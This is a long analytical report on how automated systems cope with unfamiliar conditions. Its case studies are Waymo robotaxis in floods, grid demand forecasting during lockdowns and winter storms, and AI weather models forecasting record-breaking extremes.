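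Waymo later said that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). If Knudsen's ride was one of these, "temporarily waylaid" includes quite serious delays.

Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, Houston, Dallas and Austin. It had already suspended service in San Antonio in late April (Claims Journal, 2026). Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) attributes the six pauses to cars that had driven on flooded roads. AccuWeather adds that forecasts of more rain also played a part, so cars had trouble in fewer than six of these cities. Service in Atlanta resumed after a week.

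### Stopped cars in San Francisco

Waymo's cars have also erred by being too cautious. In early May, a Waymo blocked traffic on North Lamar in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, though witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through easily (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*).

On 18 November, flooding stranded Waymo robotaxis on a larger scale in San Francisco. Downtown received 58.7 mm of rain, almost its average for all of November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had already reduced its fleet but didn't suspend the service until about 11 AM. Early reports were of two stuck cars, but Mayor Lurie later said there were at least five. One had stopped at Oak and Cole in the lane with the least water, presumably the lane other drivers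 most needed.

Another car stopped at a flooded junction with a passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, on board. Infobae reports that after half an hour of failed attempts, staff remotely manoeuvred it into the right-hand lane. That would go beyond remote assistance, so either Waymo staff can also move cars remotely in such cases or the article loosely describes advice they gave the car.

These stops don't show that Waymo had changed the behaviour behind the San Antonio accident. The recall concerns only "higher speed roadways", and the software may always have been more likely to stop on slower streets. Making it more cautious everywhere would keep some cars from driving into floods but leave more of them stopped in front of shallow water. The cars need better depth estimates or better information about the storm to reduce both errors at once.

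The right balance also depends on who is harmed when a car stops. The worked example counted an unnecessary stop as one unit of harm, but that figure should include the delay to the ambulance and the bus behind the car. If a company counts only the risk to its own vehicle and passengers, stopping seems almost harmless, and its cars will stop too often. On a fast road, the added harm to others would weaken the case for stopping in ordinary rain, but hardly in a flash flood.

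The following week, Waymo took the simpler option of pausing its Bay Area service before the storms arrived. The pause began at 4 AM on Monday 23 November, ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides. In a blog post, Waymo said it was "doing our part to keep transit corridors clear for first responders", according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This was an explicit attempt to account for costs to others, but it was made by managers who had been talking to the city for several days, and the driving software had no part in it. The pause also depended on a usable forecast, and some would-be passengers may have driven themselves through the storm.

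### No final remedy yet, and a separate freeway ban

In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and told Waymo to file an amended report describing a remedy. The coverage of the November storms mentions no finished remedy, and the Los Angeles Times report on the November pause still mentioned only the tighter weather limits and the safeguards that Waymo had said it was working on. Waymo may have improved the software without announcing it.

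California's freeway ban was announced in the same week as the San Francisco flooding, but flooding was not among the reasons for it. The DMV imposed the ban on 11 November and made it public on 17 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The latest construction-zone incident, on 5 November, involved three cars. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that on 6 November another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and that after the ban Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in all its markets.

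Waymo had already tried the kind of remedy that the flood recall lacks on an earlier problem with construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes with active construction on 18 May. Waymo first restricted freeway driving, then updated its software to recognise construction zones better and give them more priority over other freeway hazards. Every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June, but the November incidents still happened. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, and that remedy is also unfinished, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The same article reports that most of the school-bus violations now under federal investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix for them.

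A final software remedy for floods will need testing before anyone relaxes the limits. Those limits are more dependable on freeways than in floods, because freeways have fixed locations and a car that never enters one can't drive into a construction zone there.

### Are floods novel?

Flooded roads make up very little of what any one fleet encounters, even though floods are common. Waymo's cars had driven 170 million miles without a human driver by the time of the recall, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026). If the fleet met an impassable flooded lane once every 5 million miles (an invented rate), it would have only 34 examples. Many of those would come from the same few storms, so Waymo would learn less from them about a flooded creek in Texas than it would from 34 separate floods.

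A resident of a flood-prone city might avoid a certain dip in the road whenever it rains hard, without judging the water's depth. A newly arrived fleet lacks that local information, and Waymo's map changes supply some of it. AccuWeather calls this a growing problem for robotaxi companies as they expand into cities with sudden downpours and low-lying roads.

The software nevertheless had a category for potentially impassable water and put the San Antonio flood in it. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would have added little, because the car had already flagged the danger and still drove on. Engineers can test for a known hazard like this in a simulator or on a flooded track, and its rarity in everyday driving is a reason to do so.

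### Would a person have done better?

People drive into floods too. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributes over half of flood drownings in the United States to vehicles driven into hazardous water. This figure shows that people often misjudge water, but it doesn't show what share of drivers who reach floodwater enter it, because those who turn back aren't counted. The Atlanta storm stranded other vehicles besides Waymos.

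The flood incidents don't give a usable death rate for Waymo either. The car in San Antonio happened to be empty. Even if the fleet had met 34 impassable lanes without a death, the risk of death per encounter could still be as high as about 9%, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). That range is far too wide for a useful comparison with people.

There is much more evidence on ordinary driving, and it favours the robotaxis. Waymo claims, based on its own comparisons, that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven vehicles (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles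 tripled last year as the fleet grew. The falling rate supports the claim that the cars are improving but doesn't test Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

An average over all miles also says almost nothing about floods. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 is flooded, and that on those miles Waymo's cars cause 50 times as many injury crashes as human drivers do. On all other miles, they have 82% fewer. For simplicity, let the human crash rate be the same everywhere. Waymo's overall rate, as a fraction of the human one, is then

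$$0.9999 \times 0.18 + 0.0001 \times 50 \approx 0.185,$$

which is still a reduction of more than 81%. A fleet could be terrible in floods and its headline figure would hardly change.

Waymo also takes its cars off the road in some of the worst weather while many people keep driving, so a human benchmark that includes storms favors the fleet. This is partly fair, because staying off a flooded road is good judgement whoever makes the decision. But the crash figures then reflect managers' decisions about when to run the cars as well as how the cars drive. As with the blackout, the figures also leave out the delays.

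A human driver who misjudges a flood makes one mistake, but Waymo estimated in its recall form that all 3,791 vehicles had the defect, so several of them could have made the same error in one storm. But Waymo also changed the limits for all of them on the day of the accident, which no authority could do for 3,791 human drivers.

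## Electricity demand forecasts in a lockdown and a holiday freeze

Software that forecasts electricity demand is mostly advisory, unlike the software in Waymo's cars. Staff can change its forecasts before they order a power station to start. But they have to act a day or more ahead, so an error may become visible only when it is too late to start a slow plant.

### How a day-ahead forecast works

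PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes how PJM, the operator of the largest US grid, forecasts demand. Starting six days ahead, PJM receives hourly forecasts for 28 weather stations from three companies and averages them, giving more weight to the better performers. A suite of models trained on three years of data uses the weather forecasts to predict demand. A second weighted average combines the models' results, and the software updates everything hourly. Staff then correct for each model's known biases and agree on the next day's forecast with the dispatchers. Before a holiday, they check how far off the models were on the same holiday in earlier years and adjust for any repeated error.

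*Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) lists the usual inputs to demand forecasts as weather, the calendar and recent demand. Forecasters use the calendar as a proxy for what people are doing, since no sensor counts how many offices are open. Recent demand reflects changes in people's activity only after they happen.

The operator uses the forecast to decide which power stations to start and how much capacity to hold in reserve. If the forecast is too high, the operator pays for plants it doesn't need. If it is too low, the operator passes up slow-starting plants that would have been cheaper, and in a severe shortage it has to cut customers off. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG told S&P Global (2023) that operators typically overestimate demand because this gives them more plants to call on.

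Some of that caution makes sense. Suppose each megawatt of shortage costs $c_u$ and each spare megawatt costs $c_o$. The cheapest plan is to schedule capacity up to the level $q$ at which

$$P(\text{demand} \le q) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}.$$

If a shortage costs $900 per megawatt and a surplus costs $100, the operator should schedule enough power to meet demand with 90% probability. It needs to know how far demand might differ from its forecast, and past errors are a poor guide on a day unlike any in the record. The operator also chooses the shortage cost, $c_u$, so the schedule accounts for harm to people who lose power only to the extent that $c_u$ includes it.

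### The 2020 lockdowns

In spring 2020, governments closed offices and shops, and weekday electricity demand came to resemble Saturday demand. The calendar input to forecasting models still marked those days as weekdays.

Chen and colleagues compared published day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand for April 2019 and April 2020. California's average over-forecast rose from 1.28% to 5.39%, even though people had been at home for about a month and the operators had adjusted their forecasts by hand. Germany's forecasts went from 3.51% too low on average to 2.49% too high, so the average error shrank.

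That doesn't necessarily mean Germany's forecasters handled the lockdown better. Their average error moved by 6 percentage points, compared with about 4 in California. They had been forecasting too low before the pandemic, and the fall in demand may have more than offset that bias.

### Repairing the French forecast

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested several repairs. All three worked at EDF, the main French electricity provider. Their starting point was a generalized additive model, the type EDF relies on most, which is a statistical model and not a neural network. It adds up separate effects:

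$$y_t = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_{t,j}) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $y_t$ is demand, each $f_j$ is a smooth curve for one input, such as temperature, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. They fitted one model for each half-hour of the day, using data from 2012 to August 2019.

Their first repair keeps the curves but puts a multiplier on each, so that a handful of numbers can change quickly. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that changes over time, updates the multipliers after every observation. For the constant term alone, the update is

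$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + \frac{P_t}{P_t + \sigma^2}\,(y_t - \hat\theta_t),$$

where $\hat\theta_t$ is the current estimate, $P_t$ is the uncertainty about it and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. After years of stable data, $P_t$ is small and the filter barely reacts to a new error.

For example, suppose demand drops by 5,000 MW overnight and stays there, and $P_t$ is 1% of $\sigma^2$. If the filter models the true value as constant, its forecast is still about 4,670 MW too high after a week. But if the engineers add $\sigma^2$ to $P_t$ on the day of the drop, because something may have changed, the error falls to about 2,490 MW after one day and 620 MW after a week.

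Obst and colleagues added this uncertainty at the start of the French lockdown. In the first month, a filter that treated the multipliers as constant had an average error of 4.81% without the added uncertainty and 2.79% with it. The uncorrected model's error was 4.83%, so almost all of the improvement came from specifying when the break occurred. On the four-step test, people recognised the break and the software then relearned the multipliers.

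The second repair, fine-tuning, adjusts the coefficients inside the curves. It starts from the old values and takes 50 to 100 small steps towards values that fit the new data better. It changed the coefficients that link each day's demand to recent demand. Demand normally rises from Sunday to Monday and falls from Friday to Saturday, and the old coefficients reflected both changes. In lockdown, demand was similar from day to day, so the Monday coefficient fell and the Saturday one rose.

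Neither repair could help on the first morning of the French lockdown, because there was no data from it yet, but Italy had locked down a week earlier. The team fine-tuned a similar model on Italian data, measured how far its coefficients moved, scaled those changes to the size of French demand and added them to the French model. Over the first two days, this reduced the typical error (root mean square) from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW, compared with 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with a break.

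The Italian correction helped at first, but Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period the forecast was less accurate with the correction than without it. The table gives the average absolute percentage errors.

| Method | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, changing multipliers, no break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
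| Same filter with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning on French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Italian correction alone | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mix of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The mix gives more weight to whichever methods have recently improved the combined forecast. One of its models treats every day as a Saturday. On its own, that model had a 6.09% error in the first month, worse than the uncorrected model, but adding it reduced the mix's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. It forecast too low while the others forecast too high, so their errors partly cancelled.

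These results are somewhat better than an operator could have expected at the time, because the team ran the tests afterwards and used measured temperatures instead of a weather forecast. Even so, the lowest error in the first month was about twice the normal error.

### Learning continuously in Melbourne

Chen and colleagues tried to supply the missing information by giving a neural network Apple and Google data on people's movements. They trained it on several regions together because each had only a few months of pandemic data. In their simulations, it outperformed conventional methods more than threefold.

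The evidence from individual buildings is more mixed. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied 13 building complexes in Melbourne and found that pedestrian counts improved the best forecast for five of them. Continual learning made a larger difference. It updates a model with each new reading while preserving what the model learned earlier, so that a model that has adapted to empty offices can still forecast demand in full ones.

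In a comparison of many methods at one complex, the error of a neural network that stopped learning after three months grew more than sixfold in the first lockdown, making it less accurate than copying the same hour from the week before. The error of FSNet, a neural network built for continual learning, roughly doubled but was still less than a sixth of the fixed network's. FSNet was the best method at 12 of the 13 complexes. At the other, a simple linear statistical model did better than any of the machine learning methods.

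At nine complexes, the best method's errors were larger before the pandemic than in any later period. The researchers attribute this to steadier demand during lockdowns. Their use of absolute error may also have contributed, because absolute errors tend to be smaller when a building uses less electricity. The continually updated models had more data by the time the lockdowns came, which may have reduced their errors too.

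All these methods need the new conditions to last long enough to learn from. The lockdowns lasted for weeks, but forecasters had about two days to learn from the storm that hit the United States in December 2022.

### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott reached PJM's region on Friday 23 December, just before the Christmas weekend. At 5:45 that morning, PJM forecast demand of 119,745 MW for 8 AM on Saturday. *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* (Sotkiewicz, 2023) puts actual demand at 131,041 MW, including 2,500 MW that customers cut under demand-response programmes. By that figure, the forecast was 8.62% too low.

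Twelve hours later, the forecast was still 8.29% too low. The error had fallen to 3.73% by 11:45 PM and to 1.37% by 5:45 on Saturday morning. The hourly updates made the forecast more accurate, but most of the improvement came too late for a plant that needs half a day to start.

People also misread the early evidence. When staff prepared Saturday's forecast on Friday, demand was below the forecast made the day before. PJM says they concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so. Much of the cold probably hadn't arrived yet. The temperature in parts of the region fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours that day, while the previous PJM record was 22°F.

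S&P Global reports that other operators' forecasts were also off, by 9% at the Southwest Power Pool and 5.5% at MISO, which covers much of the Midwest. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, forecast demand 8% too low for 22 December. An upgrade had caused its main forecasting system to count the holiday effect twice. ERCOT noticed before the storm and switched to a backup, but the backup relied on a single weather provider and, according to an ERCOT forecaster, had larger errors than the main system would have had. New England's operator forecast its peak almost exactly, perhaps because fewer homes there heat with electricity and temperatures were closer to normal.

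### Why familiar conditions can combine into an unfamiliar one

PJM said in a statement to S&P Global that "the model had never seen the conditions that occurred on Dec. 23," citing the temperature drop, the holiday and the weekend. Training data can include many cold days and many holidays but no cold holidays. Suppose one winter day in 50 is extremely cold and each Christmas holiday lasts three days. Three years of data then contain about five extremely cold days and nine days of Christmas holiday. If the two are independent, the expected number of extremely cold Christmas holiday days is $9/50 = 0.18$, so most three-year records contain none.

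The model must then infer the combined effect from the separate ones. In a hypothetical grid, extreme cold raises demand on a working day from 110,000 MW to 135,000 MW, and a holiday in mild weather lowers it by 10,000 MW. A model that adds these effects forecasts 125,000 MW for a holiday in extreme cold. But in extreme cold, people who stay home from work heat their houses, and closed offices still need some heat to protect their pipes. If the holiday therefore lowers demand by only 2,000 MW, actual demand is 133,000 MW and the forecast is 6% too low.

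A neural network can represent such an interaction, but without examples, its estimate of the interaction's size is a guess. Checking each input separately for unusual values wouldn't help much, as with the street closed for a funeral. The exception was Elliott's rate of cooling, which was a record, so an alarm for sudden temperature drops might have caught it.

Sotkiewicz disputes that the storm was so unfamiliar. He points to 30 January 2014, when similar temperatures produced much higher demand, and advises forecasters to "forget about the calendar" and look at the weather. Both sides have a point, because PJM trained its models on three years of data, while the ten highest winter peaks he lists all date from January 2019 or earlier. If the three years ran up to the storm, PJM had the precedents in its archive but didn't train its models on them.

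The drawback of training on older data is that data centres, rooftop solar panels and new appliances change how demand responds to temperature. Staff could avoid this by searching the archive separately for similar weather, finding the cold day in 2014, and adjusting for what had changed since.

### What operators did by hand

The day before the storm, PJM's staff raised the forecast peak for 23 December from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW, which closed only a small part of the gap between the forecast and actual demand. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023) reports that they also called on more than 155,750 MW of capacity. Sotkiewicz puts that evening's demand at 136,199 MW including customers' cuts, so this capacity was nominally enough to cover the forecast error with almost 20,000 MW to spare.

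Equipment failures at power plants then reached 28,000 MW during Elliott, and fuel-related outages about 9,500 MW, according to *Winter Storm Fern*, a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor (Romero Luna, 2026). So the forecast error made the shortage worse but didn't cause it alone. On Friday, operators ordered extra plants to start, but the capacity-related orders that Sotkiewicz lists total only about 1,600 MW, and he complains that PJM gave none of them the day before.

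PJM also called on customers in demand-response programmes, declared generation emergencies and asked the public to use less electricity. The American Public Power Association reported that PJM avoided interruptions and at times helped its neighbours. The plants that fell short faced $1.8 billion in penalties, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Stakeholder Session* (2023), though a later settlement resolved the complaints over the penalties.

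### January 2026: too high this time

Three years later, during Winter Storm Fern, PJM's forecast was too high instead. On 22 January 2026, PJM forecast a record 147,347 MW for the morning of the 27th. Demand peaked at 140,049 MW on the 29th, according to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026).

PJM defends the forecast by comparing it with the record winter day a year earlier, when demand reached 144,000 MW. It adds about 2,000 MW for growth and another 2,000 MW because the forecast was 2°F colder, after allowing for effects such as wind. This is close to the method Sotkiewicz had recommended. But the day was 6°F warmer than forecast. At roughly 1,000 MW per degree, that error accounts for about 6,000 MW of the gap, which was at least 7,000 MW.

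Closed schools and offices probably explain some of the rest, and PJM says remote work has made closures more common. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 PM, but schools announce closures between 10 PM and 5 AM, a few hours before the morning peak. Nobody collects the announcements in one place or a common format. As in the lockdowns, the calendar showed a working day when many people were at home. This is a failure at the first step of the test, and a better model couldn't fix it without a feed of closure announcements.

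The monthly average hides larger errors on individual days. Alison Silverstein, a consultant and former regulatory official, told S&P Global after Elliott that what matters is "not the mean but the misses". Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, put PJM's average hourly error for January at 1.73%. On 27 January, according to PA Environment Daily (2026), PJM was forecasting a peak of 145,300 MW for the 29th. That forecast was 3.7% too high, only two days ahead.

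PJM had to act on even earlier forecasts because of how the gas market works at weekends. It had to commit gas plants by 9 AM on Friday for them to run from Saturday to Tuesday morning. Over ten days, PJM paid $805 million in uplift, which compensates plants that run on its orders when market prices don't cover their costs. Electricity buyers ultimately pay for this. The over-forecast explains only part of the uplift, because PJM also scheduled plants early in case they couldn't start in the cold or obtain gas.

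Extra pollution may also have harmed people near the power stations. A federal emergency order allowed plants to exceed the limits in their environmental permits, and 39 generating units did so for a combined 1,035 hours. Neither the forecast error nor the uplift bill includes this pollution.

Romero Luna credits PJM's conservative measures since Elliott with cutting fuel-related outages at a storm's peak from about 9,500 MW to 1,600 MW. Equipment failures also fell, but still reached 18,000 MW.

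PJM therefore still relies on trained models and staff corrections, but it now schedules more plants in advance when a forecast looks risky. It is also studying how to include closures in its forecasts. New England's operator is adding cities to its weather inputs. After Winter Storm Elliott, ERCOT planned to buy another outside forecast as a backup.

Romero Luna thinks the underlying problem is with the power stations. PJM currently pays some plants to be available even though they need 48 hours to start. He proposes that PJM either accept early scheduling and set clear rules for it, or require plants to be able to start within the day-ahead market's timeframe or to be running already when it issues an alert. If more plants could start within a day, PJM could wait for a later forecast. For Saturday's peak during Elliott, waiting even a few more hours would have more than halved the forecast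 error.

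## AI weather forecasts of record-breaking events

PJM's demand models depend on weather forecasts, as do flood warnings, evacuation orders and decisions to lower a reservoir before a storm. Forecasting centres have begun to run machine-learning models alongside the physics-based ones they have relied on for half a century. A forecast is only advice, but if it misses a storm, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in which model to trust.

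Weather forecasting also provides far more evidence on unfamiliar conditions than the earlier cases do. Waymo's cars have encountered only a few flooded roads, and holiday freezes are rare, but a weather record is broken somewhere on Earth almost every day. Researchers can therefore test forecasts on hundreds of thousands of readings outside the historical range. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record* that hot records over land are now set several times more often than they would be in a stable climate, so this evidence is growing.

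### Two ways to compute tomorrow's weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes, uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each box changes over the next few minutes, and then repeats the calculation. It approximates processes smaller than a box, such as individual storm clouds.

A learned model skips the equations. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write its single step as

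$$\mathbf{x}(t+\Delta t) = \mathcal{N}_\theta(\mathbf{x}(t)),$$

where $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the state of the global atmosphere, $\Delta t$ is usually 6 to 24 hours and $\mathcal{N}_\theta$ is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until its outputs match what happened next in about 40 years of past weather. For a longer forecast, the network takes its own output as the next input. The past weather usually comes from ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs the atmosphere by combining old observations with a physics-based model.

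AI forecasts work very well in ordinary weather. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 peer-reviewed studies. It cites a result in which GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures. HRES is the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and most of the studies below use it or its sister ensemble as the benchmark.

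It is less clear what the networks have learned. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran Pangu-Weather, another learned model, with different step lengths. Its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps. The team also trained networks to predict the past, and one succeeded for 6.5 days, although solving the physical equations backwards makes small errors grow rapidly. Their explanation is that learned models pick up the net effect of small, fast processes on large ones without simulating them, and so avoid the errors that simulation would amplify. If so, good scores on ordinary days don't show that a network has learned the physics it would need to forecast a record-breaking event. The physical equations, by contrast, still apply above the highest temperature ever measured.

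### Storms missing from the training data

An early test used the 2017 storm that hit California's Oroville Dam. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) gave AI weather models a version of the storm set in a warmer future climate and compared their output with a physics-based simulation. Two of the models lost almost all of the climate-change signal within 24 hours.

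In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on data with all strong tropical cyclones removed, then tested it on Category 5 storms, the strongest class. Messori and colleagues report that the model struggled to predict them. Because the researchers had removed the strong storms, they knew the model wasn't drawing on past examples of them, which nobody can be sure of with an ordinary model.

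Sun and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in 2026, when they studied the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. It was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. The researchers think this was possible because the training data included dynamically similar storms from other parts of the world, and they call this transfer "translocation".

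### A quarter of a million records

The largest test is Zhang and colleagues' *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). They took every land reading in 2018 and 2020 that broke the training-period record at its grid point. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) mostly beat HRES, a physics-based model, across all cases. But Messori and colleagues write that HRES beat all three on the records at nearly all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

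The count overstates the independent evidence, because one heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring grid points. But individual events show a similar weakness. In July 2021, rain in Henan broke China's national hourly record. GraphCast located the rain better than HRES but underestimated the total, even in forecasts that started as the event began. In December 2022, a cold front cut temperatures on the US High Plains by more than 34°C in 12 hours, apparently in the same outbreak that reached PJM as Winter Storm Elliott. Three to four days ahead, learned models timed and placed the front better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the learned models did not reproduce its extreme sharpness. The researchers who studied the front speculate that the learned models gave it the typical speed of past fronts, which happened to be about right.

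Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have limited ability to extrapolate, but several replies in 2026 argued that the test partly measured something else.

### Why a forecast of the average misses records

Most of the models in that test output a single value for each place and time, and many such models train by minimising squared error. If $Y$ is the temperature that will occur and $x$ is the forecast, the expected squared error is

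$$E[(Y-x)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-x)^2,$$

which is smallest when $x$ equals $E[Y]$, the average of all the possible outcomes.

Suppose a city's record is 40°C. Given today's atmosphere, there is a 20% chance that hot air will reach the city tomorrow and bring 43°C, and an 80% chance that it will miss and leave 38°C. The best forecast by squared error is

$$0.2 \times 43 + 0.8 \times 38 = 39\text{°C},$$

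a temperature that will not occur. The model may have picked up the 20% chance of a record correctly, but its output doesn't contain that information, so nobody who plans from the forecast can give it any weight.

On the days that reach 43°C, this forecast is 4°C too low. If the hot outcome were 46°C instead, the average would be 39.6°C and the forecast would be 6.4°C too low. The error grows with the margin even though the forecast is a perfect average. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore argue that the growing errors Zhang and colleagues found are not by themselves evidence of a failure to extrapolate.

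Each HRES forecast simulates one physically possible future. If HRES produced each of the two outcomes as often as it really happens, it would forecast 43°C on a fifth of such days and predict about the right number of records, though often on the wrong days.

### One hundred days, ten records

Whether false alarms count against a forecast depends on how researchers score it. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, scored the same forecasts for 2022 in several ways. HRES missed 47% of the heat records that occurred, and 65% of the heat records it predicted were false alarms. GraphCast missed 70%, but only 50% of its predictions were false alarms.

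Rounded a little, those rates give the following results over 100 days on which ten records fall.

| Forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Other days, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold (similar to HRES) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
| Cautious (similar to GraphCast) | 3 | 7 | 3 | 87 |

The bold model scores higher, five to three, if researchers look only at the ten days with records, but the cautious model does better if they count every error equally, with 10 errors to 15. Looking only at record days would also give a perfect score to a model that predicted a record every day, because it ignores that model's 90 false alarms. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

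Biegert and colleagues found the same reversal in the real scores. HRES generally had the smallest squared error on record-breaking days. But on a score that covers all days and emphasizes values beyond the record, HRES did considerably worse than every learned model at longer lead times. This score also has a bias, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far on either side of the record. With those weights, the bold model in the table has a penalty of 35 and the cautious one 16, the opposite of the ranking most flood planners would want.

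The right weights depend on what the forecast is for. Let a miss cost $m$ and a false alarm cost $f$. The bold model's errors then cost $5m + 10f$ and the cautious model's cost $7m + 3f$, so the bold model is better whenever a miss costs more than 3.5 times as much as a false alarm. Messori and colleagues describe a study of real temperature and wind forecasts with a similar pattern. HRES was worth more to users whose protection was cheap relative to the losses it prevented, and AIFS was worth more to users whose protection was expensive.

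A user who ignores costs to others may therefore choose the wrong model. Suppose a dam operator is choosing between two models with the error rates in the table to decide whether to lower a reservoir before possible record rain. A false alarm costs the operator $50,000 in lost electricity sales. A miss costs the operator $100,000 in repairs and people downstream $2 million. If the operator counts only its own losses, a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the cautious model looks better. Including the downstream losses makes a miss 42 times as bad, and the bold model is then clearly better.

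### What averaging leaves unexplained

Averaging explains why single-valued learned models predict too few records, but it can't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on record days. In the city example, the average forecast has a squared error of 16 when 43°C occurs. A single run that picks between the two outcomes is exactly right a fifth of the time and 5°C too low the rest of the time, so its expected squared error is $0.8 \times 25 = 20$. If HRES had the same information as the learned models, its errors should have been slightly larger than theirs, even on record days.

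HRES did better on heat records partly because it predicted about 1.5 times as many as occurred, and a score restricted to record days rewards overprediction. However, it predicted roughly the right number of cold and wind records. The data used to check the forecasts may also have favoured HRES, since they came from its own starting conditions. Pangu-Weather is at a further disadvantage because it trains on absolute error, which favours the median outcome (38°C in the city example) over the average.

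Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 with different reference data to check whether the choice of reference affected the results. The ranking of HRES and the learned models on temperature could reverse depending on the reference, but HRES had the smaller error on observed wind records with every reference they used. The wind results are therefore the best remaining evidence that these single-valued models have a real weakness in forecasting values beyond the record, though that weakness might come from smoothing rather than a failure to extrapolate.

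By contrast, in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model's single-valued forecasts before scoring them. The AI models GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, including at record thresholds. The team fitted the correction to the same data they used for scoring, so the results show how much information the forecasts contain, not how well a forecaster could have used it at the time.

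### Ensembles on record heat

An ensemble avoids the averaging problem by producing many possible futures. ECMWF runs its physics-based model 50 times with small variations, and newer learned models can also generate dozens of outcomes. If two of the 50 runs exceed the record, the forecast probability of a new record is 4%. The dam operator should act when the probability exceeds $f/(f+m)$, which is about 33% if it counts only its own losses and 2.3% if it includes losses downstream. The same forecast can be used with either threshold, which makes the disagreement about costs explicit.

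*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's ensemble on heat over land in 2022. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). For records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than ECMWF's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

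The number of complete misses matters even more for a planner. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every run in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In those cases, a probability read straight off the runs would have been zero, and a dam operator using it would have had no reason to act at any cost ratio. When temperatures in London broke the local record on 19 July 2022, even the ECMWF runs that started 12 hours earlier were all too cool.

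A standard statistical correction cut ECMWF's complete misses to 9–16%, about as low as the learned models' rate. However, the corrected forecasts predicted records too often, and their overall score improved by only 14%. Some of the learned models' advantage therefore comes from a more realistic forecast spread, which older methods can also provide.

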